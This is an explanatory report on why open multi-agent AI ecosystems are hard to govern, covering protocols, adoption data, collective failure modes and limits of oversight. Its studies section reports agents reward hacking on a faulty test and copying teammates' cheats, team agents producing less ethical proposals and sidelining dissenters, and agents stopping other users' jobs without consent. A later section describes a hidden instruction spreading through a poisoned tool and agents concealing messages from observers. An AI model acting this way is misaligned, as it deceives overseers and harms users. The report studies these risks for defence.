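# Governing open multi-agent ecosystems: why collective behaviour is hard to constrain and what could constrain it

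## What is an open multi-agent ecosystem?

An open multi-agent ecosystem is a setting in which AI agents with many different owners interact, and no central party decides which agents can join or holds them to common rules. Anyone can deploy an agent into it, and the agents find and use one another while they work. They buy things, change files and pass on tasks, often taking several steps in a row without a person checking. A combination of agents that nobody planned or oversees can therefore cause harm.

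An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats the cycle. The model alone only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a catalogue or making a payment, and feeds the outcome back to the model, which can then change its approach. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, does not count a system without this cycle as an agent. The report uses words such as "plan" and "negotiate" to describe patterns in an agent's output, without making claims about understanding or intent.

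Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and a deployer, the person or organisation that puts it into operation. A bank that runs an agent on its own accounts is both. Someone who uses a company's travel assistant is the principal, and the company is the deployer.

Agents affect one another through the protocols, registries, marketplaces, payment systems and networks they share. Reid and colleagues call this shared infrastructure the substrate. Two agents that never exchange a message can still interfere with each other if both edit the same file or bid in the same market. Composition means joining agents and tools from different makers into one working chain, which an agent often assembles at run time. A handoff is the point in the chain where one agent passes a task, data or authority to another.

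Collective behaviour is a pattern that emerges from the interaction of many agents and that no single agent shows. If ten thousand shopping agents read the same price cut and all switch seller within a minute, the mass switch is a collective behaviour, though each agent did only what its owner wanted. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a government summary from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, starts from the premise that individually safe agents do not necessarily form a safe system.

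Writers on agents use "open" in three senses. Open participation means that anyone can deploy an agent without needing approval. An open protocol is a published set of message rules that anyone may implement. An open model or open-source agent has weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or program code that anyone can download. Of the three, open participation is what makes an ecosystem hard to govern, because it removes the party that could set conditions of entry.

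Open protocols and open code can exist without open participation. Huawei uses a public protocol, Agent2Agent, to connect the assistant in its operating system with agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), but the apps sit on Huawei's own developer platform. Microsoft sells a personal agent based on the open-source code of OpenClaw, a free agent that anyone can run, and adds administrative controls for companies. Still, both make open participation easier. With a public protocol, strangers can connect their agents without the custom code that each new pairing used to need, and a person who hosts a downloaded agent at home doesn't need an agent platform to enrol it.

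### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The tiers differ in who holds three powers.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Who sees activity | Who can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation | That organisation, across the whole system | That organisation, for any agent |
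| Federated governance: several organisations under a common framework | The participants by agreement, or a platform that sets the terms | Each participant sees its own agents; the framework sees the whole if participants share data or the platform monitors it | Each participant stops its own; the framework can suspend others if its terms and systems allow |
| Open environments: no central authority | Each deployer for its own agents; voluntary groups for their members | Each deployer sees its own agents; nobody sees the whole | Each deployer stops its own; nobody can stop agents everywhere |

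A company that runs an internal help desk, or coding agents on a private codebase, has singular governance. It has the authority to inspect and switch off everything, but it may not be able to control the agents in practice, because they can act faster than its staff can review their actions.

Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. The framework for agents has a contractual part, which covers matters like liability and disputes, and a technical part, which supplies common message formats, identity systems and monitoring. Online marketplaces are a typical case. The operator sets terms for every seller's pricing agent, can watch price movements across all of them and can suspend an agent that breaks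 the terms, which no seller can do to a competitor.

In open environments, a deployer still governs its own agent, and the operator of a registry or payment service can refuse to serve an agent, but the refused agent can go elsewhere. Reid and colleagues see two ways for a deployer to respond. It can restrict its agent's tools and goals until a hostile party could not make the agent do much damage. Or it can take part in polycentric governance, in which several independent, overlapping bodies make rules instead of one central authority. The deployer adopts a voluntary standard, and its agent looks for counterparties that meet the same standard. The standard does not cover agents whose owners have not adopted it.

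The tier depends on the relationship between two agents, not on their technology. A hotel's booking agent is in a federated arrangement when it serves the agent of a known customer who has accepted the hotel's terms, but in an open environment when an unknown agent comes in through the public web form. An agent can change tiers by accident if it follows a link to outside infrastructure that a counterparty gave it.

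*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) draws a simpler division between systems that engineers design and run inside one company and internet-wide systems in which agents discover each other through open registries. This describes the two extremes well but leaves out the federated systems in between, which include many of the working links between companies' agents and in which somebody has the standing to make rules.

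### The example of X, Y and Z

A user asks a shopping assistant run by company X to find a cheap washing machine. To get current prices, the assistant searches for an agent that can compare them and picks one run by company Y. Y's agent calls a tool that publisher Z put in a public registry, and the tool fetches and ranks the offers. Y's agent then passes the ranking to X's assistant, which buys the machine at the top of the list.

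No human chose this combination. The user chose X's assistant and has never heard of Y or Z. X has no contract with Z and may not know that Z was involved, and Z does not know who the user is. The roles are also only partly clear. The user is the principal of X's assistant and X is its deployer, but Y's agent acts for Y and, during the task, also for a user whom Y cannot identify.

Two protocols make such a chain practical. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. A publisher runs a server that offers functions and data in a standard format, and any compatible application can use them. The MCP specification requires the application to get the user's consent before it invokes a tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

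Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025, lets agents delegate tasks to one another without a person arranging each handoff. An agent's owner publishes an agent card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it, for other agents to read. A2A does not prescribe how agents find the card, so they may use a registry, a developer's settings or a standard location on the owner's website.

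In the example, X's assistant reaches Y's agent over A2A, and Y's agent reaches Z's tool over MCP. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how the assistant chooses Y's agent. The assistant requests the candidates' cards, puts their text into its language model's input, and decides from it which agent to call. Y wrote the text of its own card, which includes a free-form description and a list of skills. Nobody at X needs to read that text before the assistant acts on it.

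Reid and colleagues discuss a similar hypothetical, in which a purchasing agent connects to a product-comparison service that it found in a public directory. They point out that if the service skews its comparisons or quietly collects the data passing through it, there is no review board to withdraw it and no forum in which to complain. The damage would also spread beyond the agents, because the purchase involves real money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the term "permeability" for the extent to which events in a market of transacting agents can influence the human economy, and vice versa.

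### How far such ecosystems existed in 2026

To describe how companies were using agents in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. The two main kinds of deployment were productivity agents for a company's own staff and tightly restricted customer-facing agents that do jobs like turning submitted documents into structured records. Agents were rarely designed to coordinate with each other. Coding tools started worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, and colleagues' assistants sometimes interacted through a shared calendar or document, but the team had not yet seen a company deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. In customer-facing systems that chained several agents together, often only one was active at a time. These findings come from conversations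 with a selection of firms, not a count of deployments, so they are better evidence about established companies than about hobbyists or start-ups.

The organisations that promote the protocols report more activity. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, and that some were using it in production in supply chains, finance and insurance. Declaring support takes little effort, though. The production uses that the Agentic AI Foundation describes in most detail, at Huawei and in Tencent's messaging app WeChat, link companies that had already agreed to work together. They show that agents of different firms can exchange tasks at scale under federated governance.

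A newer study, from November 2026, comes closer to measuring the open case. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million registered web domains and obtained 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. The method misses cards in private registries or behind a login, and it discards any card that lacks one of the eight fields required by version 1.0 of A2A, so the number of working A2A agents is almost certainly higher. But the study checked the standard public address, which is one of the few places where a stranger's agent would know to look. In a 2026 survey cited in the study, 57% of professionals reported having agents in production, which suggests that many firms had agents but very few had put one where an unknown agent could find it.

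*Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (June 2026) similarly reports that agents find each other by name through the closed registries of their own platforms and are only beginning to leave "closed-world" deployments. One small exception is the AI Village, an experiment that the organisation Sage has run for more than a year. Agents there that were instructed to contact outsiders built a public code repository as a meeting point and listed themselves in public agent registries.

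Registries that anyone can join produce much larger figures, but these greatly overstate the number of working agents. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on public blockchains. It drew more than 170,000 registrations on three of them between its launch on 29 January 2026 and 13 May. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one live service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. Many of the rest were placeholders. On two of the three chains, the top 1% of wallets held most of the registered agents (58.5% on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base).

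Tools had become much more open than agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that appeared on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Their publishers included AI companies, a bank and independent open-source developers. Software work accounted for about two thirds of the tools and 90% of downloads. Over those 16 months, tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of use, while the share of tools that only read or analyse fell. Stein also found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026.

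Stein's usage figures count downloads, so they can't be used to determine whether a person or an agent picked a tool, or whether the tool was ever called. Some registries do let agents choose. ClawHub, where OpenClaw agents get new skills, had more than 10,700 packages by early 2026, and Ruan notes that any agent can adopt any of them without permission. So by early 2026 the link from Y's agent to Z's tool was fairly ordinary technology, while the link from X's assistant to an unfamiliar Y was possible but uncommon.

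Consumers faced fewer obstacles to using agents than companies did. Personal agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes take open-ended requests, and their users can approve them immediately, without going through a risk or compliance department. Reid and colleagues found that such agents were starting to use services that businesses had built for human customers. Payment companies had begun to support them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders at two large banks authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and lets the merchant and card issuer recognise that an agent made it.

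## How can agents that each follow the rules cause harm together?

When a developer tests an agent alone, the test covers situations the developer thought of. In a group, many of an agent's inputs are the outputs of other agents that are reacting to it, so some situations arise only when the agents interact. A safety property such as "does not overload the services it calls" can therefore hold for every agent in isolation but fail for the group.

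In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that a collection of aligned agents, meaning AI systems that act in line with human values, is not necessarily an aligned collective. They also argue that no shared environment will contain only aligned agents. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and return with a catch, so the captains have less reason to turn back next time.

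The harm in that story depends on ten captains ignoring the warning. Harm can also arise when nobody behaves badly. A simple example is the way computer programs handle failed requests.

### How one failed request becomes 81

Suppose that, in the washing machine purchase, X's assistant asks Y's agent for offers, Y's agent calls Z's tool, Z's tool queries a seller's price service, and the price service reads a database. The assistant, agent, tool and price service each follow the same rule: if a request fails, try again, up to three attempts in total.

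Now the database stops responding. The price service tries to read it three times, then reports a failure to Z's tool. Z's tool calls the service twice more, making nine attempts in all to read the database. Y's agent calls Z's tool three times, which raises the total to 27, and X's assistant calls Y's agent three times. One shopper's request therefore leads to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 attempts to read the database.

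Each retry rule is reasonable on its own, because most failures are brief. If every read fails independently with probability p, the average number of reads per request is (1 − p⁸¹)/(1 − p). With p = 0.1 that is 1.11 reads, and the request almost certainly succeeds. With p = 0.9 it is 10, and when every read fails it is 81. The extra load arrives when the database is least able to handle it, and X sees only its own three calls.

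Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its guide to running reliable services, has a similar example with three layers and four attempts each, which gives 64 attempts. It also explains how retries can make an overload grow. A service that can answer 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. Those 100 are retried a second later alongside 10,100 new ones, so the service receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The excess keeps growing and may eventually crash the service. If rejecting a request takes a lot of work, the overload can continue even after new requests drop to 9,000 a second. Google reports that this pattern has contributed to several cascading failures.

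The chapter recommends waiting for random and increasing intervals between attempts, capping each server's retries, and retrying at only one layer. Any deployer can adopt the first two measures independently, but choosing the layer requires someone who knows the whole chain and can instruct every part of it. Google can do this within its own systems, whereas nobody can do it across X, Y and Z.

### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

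*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification of these failures. It sorts them by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle, which require pulling over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which require pulling over to the left. Although each model followed a correct rule for its own country, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases in simulated traffic, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

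Conflict occurs when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In the standard example, a shared fishery, each agent gains by catching more, and together they empty the lake. In GovSim, a set of simulations covering a lake, a pasture and industrial pollution, even the best of 15 language models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

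Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. If the pricing software at neighbouring petrol stations learns to keep prices high, the stations profit at drivers' expense.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing a goal that clashes with the common good. The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

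- **Information asymmetries:** agents hold private information, which can lead to deception or failed bargains.
- **Network effects:** a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, can change the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training, competition and users' choices can favour agents with undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops, much like the retries above.
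- **Commitment and trust:** agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would benefit both sides.
- **Emergent agency:** a combination of harmless systems can have goals or abilities that none of its parts has.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents open up new attacks, such as a malicious instruction that passes from one agent to the next.

The factors overlap, and the report doesn't estimate how often any of them causes harm.

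### Agents with different principals and one budget

The traffic and fishery simulations used older models. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in a situation closer to an open ecosystem, where each agent acted for a different person and all of them needed the same limited resource.

In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for everyone. When a single Claude Opus 5 agent served all the researchers, it achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they had no way to communicate. Many agents did nothing. As teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%.

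Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an individual user could still object to an outcome that is better for the group.

Paliskara and colleagues found that simple measures worked well. In a simulated clinic where each caller had a separate agent, Opus 5 teams met the needs of both the urgent patient and the patient who had to move in 70.5% of cases. When the researchers gave every agent stricter booking instructions, the figure rose to 95.3%, above the 84.3% for a single coordinating agent. In the computing-budget task, adding a team leader helped at every team size. But the researchers could instruct every agent and appoint a leader, whereas in an open ecosystem each agent gets its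 instructions from its own deployer and a would-be leader has no authority over the others.

### Conventions and opinions that no agent chose

Groups of agents can also settle on a common behaviour that nobody asked for. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Twenty-four agents running the same language model met in random pairs, and each named one letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five meetings, but its instructions did not mention a wider group.

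With three of the four models in the study, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also converged. Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them at the start.

To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history chose each letter about equally often, but groups favoured M. The bias came from how agents reacted to a mixed history. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing an agent's first choice would not reveal this bias, which appears only after the agent has interacted with others.

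Agents that always used the other letter could overturn a settled convention if they made up a large enough share of the group. That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on.

It doesn't matter which letter a group of agents prefers. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used words for social categories instead of letters and found that interaction between agents could amplify a model's bias, create one or reverse it. Given a choice between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although individual agents had nearly the same tendencies across all four models.

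The outcome also depended on the size of the group. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more. The same word won every time once a group passed a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000. A trial with a handful of agents can therefore give the wrong answer about a large population. To simulate large groups without calling the model each time, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history and ran the simulations from those probabilities.

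Pressure from a majority can also hold a group in a position that its members would not take by themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed one agent at a time the opinions of all the others and asked it to pick between two positions, A and B. Let m be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For nearly all the models and topics they tried, the probability that an agent picks A was close to

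P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own leaning towards A.

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent picks A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 95% of them hold B. A group that starts mostly on B then stays at about 94% support for B, even though every member leans towards A. If h rises to 0.4, the agents' own leaning is strong enough to move the group to A.

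De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. About 60% of the pairs for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model fell in the range where a group can get stuck. Other pairs fell outside it. For example, groups of Gemma agents always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, and the group kept that opinion after the researchers removed the 35 agents. In this study, "misaligned" means only that a group has left the position it would take if it started evenly split, which need not be harmful.

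### Rules that agents keep alone and drop in company

Agents in the naming game broke no rule. Other experiments test whether agents that do have rules still follow them when working in a group.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same business tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents with different roles. They modelled ten of the twelve tasks on cases of US regulators acting against companies, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals were better for business but less ethical than the single agents' proposals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

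The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager agent split the task into pieces, any ethical limit it did not write into a piece tended to disappear. Second, agents that raised concerns got no answer, and the others then left them off later emails. These teams had one owner and one goal, but limits could be lost just as easily when one company's agent hands a task to another's. If X's assistant asks Y's agent only for the cheapest washing machine, the user's other conditions don't reach Y's agent.

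The result depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings but stayed at full size in the third, a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT models.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested an explicit rule against reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The 17 experiments gave programming problems to 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6-luna. One of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited agents from bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

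Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when they could not have copied a teammate because the shared record of submissions was still empty. Vaid found that the rise was caused by a single sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. A single agent with the same instruction would therefore have been just as likely to cheat as a team agent in the first round.

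Separately, cheating also spread between teammates. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats that agents saw. Showing one cheat instead of none raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

The "accepted" label was only part of the reason agents copied cheats, since most also copied one that the record labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, and that the record also gives them working code for a test that honest code cannot pass.

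To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

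Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Only some models, then, are susceptible to a teammate's example, and developers may be able to train this susceptibility away. But a deployer in an open ecosystem cannot choose which models its agent will meet.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

A sceptic could say that these groups were small, that the researchers' prompts steered them, and that their members were all alike. The size objection is the weakest. Vaid's networks had 256 agents, and in Flint and colleagues' simulations the collective bias grew with the population. But larger groups don't always behave worse. In Vaid's teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. So it would be unwise to extrapolate from one group size to another, whether the small group looks safe or dangerous.

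Prompting is a more serious problem. One sentence in the prompt produced most of Vaid's first-round cheating, Shen and colleagues wrote tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and the naming game rewarded agents for matching. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often such things happen in practice. Still, deployed agents have prompts too, and these could plausibly include a sentence stating that code is accepted once it passes the tests.

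Each of these groups ran on a single model, whereas an open ecosystem mixes models. Members like Claude Opus 5.5 might stop a cheat from spreading, but mixing models can also create problems, as it did with the two driving models. Real-world agents may also be more alike than you would expect from their number, because many developers build on the same few base models.

These experiments also do not prove that aligned agents can form a misaligned collective. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) supports that claim and argues that alignment "does not compose", but concedes that the studies define alignment in different ways and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments show that good behaviour in a test of one agent is weak evidence about how a group will behave, but they do not settle whether a group of perfectly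 aligned agents would fail.

None of the experiments observed language-model agents in real deployment. The cascading failures that Google describes happened in live systems, and the best-measured case, on petrol prices, comes from a real market, but both involved software much simpler than language-model agents.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. It learns from past sales, costs and competitors' prices, and changes a station's price without a person's approval. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between the retail price and the cost of the fuel.

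No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. If at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017. Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. They reasoned that a brand's head office may help its stations pay for the software.

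*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two members of the team, reports that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, and by much more at stations with competitors nearby than at those without. In markets of two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper reports that in two-station markets, margins rose only if both stations had adopted. This strongly suggests that the effect comes from interaction, because if the software merely helped a station judge demand, a station that adopted alone should also have gained.

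The pricing data also suggest how it worked. Once every station in a market had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but not more likely to follow an increase. A station that lowers its price gains few customers if its rival matches the cut at once, so neither station has much reason to cut first.

The researchers inferred adoption of the software from stations' behaviour, and they could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same program. They also know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any software company or petrol brand. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites the case, alongside the 2010 Flash Crash in share trading, as harm from interaction that has no single culprit. Clark and Ershov point out that in most jurisdictions a company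 that adopts pricing software on its own, without communicating with its competitors, does not break competition law, so every station may have acted legally even though drivers paid more.

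## Why does openness weaken central control?

A company that runs every agent in a system can admit agents, identify them, observe them, test them together, stop them and penalise whoever misuses them. Open participation weakens all six powers, largely because of what Reid and colleagues call the "absence of convening authority". No party has the standing to issue identities to every agent, order a shutdown across deployments or set any other rule for the whole population. Controls exist only where volunteers build them, so some agents always remain outside them.

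### Admission

When one application contains all the agents, its owner controls the models, prompts, tools and permissions. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), which proposes infrastructure to connect agents of different organisations, notes that identity and discovery are simple in this setting because the trusted components are already known. The owner can also set conditions for entry, such as requiring a seller's agent to pass a test or leave a deposit, and sellers comply because they have no other way in.

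An open ecosystem has many entry points. If one registry rejects Z's tool, Z can list it in another or host it on its own website, where Y's agent may still find it.

Each deployer can still decide which agents its own agent deals with. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company confine its agents to infrastructure it trusts and write a policy on which unfamiliar agents they may deal with, at what stakes and after what checks. X could limit its shopping assistant to twenty comparison agents its staff have vetted. This would protect X's users, but the assistant would miss better offers from agents that nobody at X has heard of, and finding such offers is the main attraction of open discovery.

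*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes a larger version of the same idea, in which agents trade in markets separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and people would check outputs before they affected the real world. Such a market needs an operator to decide what crosses its boundary. This restores control by giving up some openness, but the operator cannot control agents that stay outside the market.

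### Identification

A company or commercial agent platform can give an identifier to each of its own agents. A self-hosted agent has no comparable issuer, and platforms have no incentive to issue identities to agents they don't control. An agent without a lasting identity can cheat one counterparty and approach the next as a newcomer. One owner can also pose as many different owners, which is called a Sybil attack.

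The web solved a similar problem without a central authority. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, issues the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website, and nearly every site now uses certificates of this kind. Reid and colleagues call Let's Encrypt the closest analogue to what agents need, but say that no such issuer exists for agents and that nobody has the standing or the funding model to build one. The analogy is also limited because a basic web certificate shows only that someone controls a domain name, and a counterparty needs to know much more before it lets an agent spend money.

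### Observation

In a closed system, the developers own the logs (*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, 2025). A marketplace operator that sits between traders can also map which agents influence which. According to Reid and colleagues, this kind of monitoring doesn't transfer to open environments because no platform sits between the participants.

In one illustration of the problem, an attacker contributes a routine-looking update to a popular tool that many companies' agents use. The tool still returns the expected data but adds a hidden instruction. Some agents follow the instruction, while others include it in summaries they send to agents at partner organisations. Within hours, agents at dozens of unrelated organisations are following it. Each organisation sees an ordinary message from a tool or partner it trusts, so only someone who could compare their logs would detect the attack.

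Companies could agree to compare logs, and a sample of agents can be enough to detect a widespread fault. If a fault affects 5% of agents, the chance that at least one of 100 randomly chosen agents shows it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. But companies that volunteer are not a random sample, and a pool of large retailers could easily miss a fault that affects only hobbyists' agents. Reid and colleagues say that methods for monitoring across voluntary participants are at an early stage and that there is no settled institution to run them.

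*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) argues that even an observer who reads every message may fail to recognise harmful coordination, because agents can hide information in text that looks innocent. Closed systems have this problem too, but a single operator can inspect the agents or require them to use a fixed message format. Nobody can require that of every agent on the internet.

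### Testing

By Ruan's figure, ClawHub has 10,700 packages. To check every ordered chain of three different packages, a tester would have to test 10,700 × 10,699 × 10,698 chains, or about 1.22 trillion.

| Packages available | Ordered pairs | Ordered chains of three | Time to test every chain of three, at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,450 | 117,600 | 33 hours |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 997 million | 32 years |
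| 10,700 | 114 million | 1.22 trillion | 39,000 years |

Nobody can test every combination of packages in the public registry. A company with 50 approved tools could test every chain of three in a weekend. At a million tests a second, doing the same for the registry would take two weeks, and testing every chain of four would take about 415 years. Each new package adds another 343 million chains of three. These counts also leave out differences between versions, prompts and users' requests, and an agent may behave differently when it runs the same chain twice.

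Most of these chains are useless, and testers don't normally try everything. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to combinatorial interaction testing, an established software engineering method for finding faults that occur only with particular combinations of settings. A tester could similarly concentrate on the most popular packages. This would find many faults, but a clean result would not show whether the skipped chains have faults.

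Testing each package separately doesn't fill the gap. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that two agents which cannot reach a forbidden outcome alone may be able to reach it together. In Spera's model, an agent starts with a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities jointly produce new ones. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything an agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Let u₁ be the ability to read private files, u₂ the ability to send messages to strangers, and f the leaking of those files, with the rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

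cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Two agents may be able to leak files together even though neither can alone, so separate tests can be correct and still miss the risk. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

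With the same model, a program doesn't have to check the trillion chains one by one. It can find everything that a collection of capabilities can produce by computing the closure once, and the work grows only with n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of prerequisites in any rule. If each of the 10,700 packages is one capability, and there are 100,000 rules with at most three prerequisites each, this takes about 311,000 basic steps. Getting the list of rules is harder. A company can compile it for its own tools, but in an open registry the descriptions come from publishers who may leave things out or lie, and new packages keep arriving.

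#### Limits at each interface

It is more practical to limit what an agent can do at each interface, whatever combination led it there. Reid and colleagues recommend hard caps on how fast an agent acts, how often it calls tools and how much it consumes in total. For example, X could stop its assistant from spending more than €600 on a washing machine. The cap would apply to all 1.22 trillion chains, and to chains that include packages nobody has written yet. Reid and colleagues also recommend treating the output of remote tools as untrusted and removing anything that looks like an instruction.

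Such limits miss harms in which every step is acceptable on its own. If one company's agent may read a file and another's may send messages, the two can leak the file together without either exceeding its permissions. The limits also miss false content in a valid form. If a seller pays Z to rank its machine first, the user gets a bad deal even though the ranking has the right format and the price is below €600.

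Limits on individual agents can also miss the harm they cause together. If 10,000 agents may each send five requests a second, they can send 50,000 a second to a service that can answer 10,000. The service can reject the excess, but it cannot make the agents spread out their requests, and rejected requests lead to retries. In the German petrol markets, a limit on each station's price changes might have blocked extreme prices, but probably not the moderate ones that raised margins across a whole market.

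#### Tests that go stale

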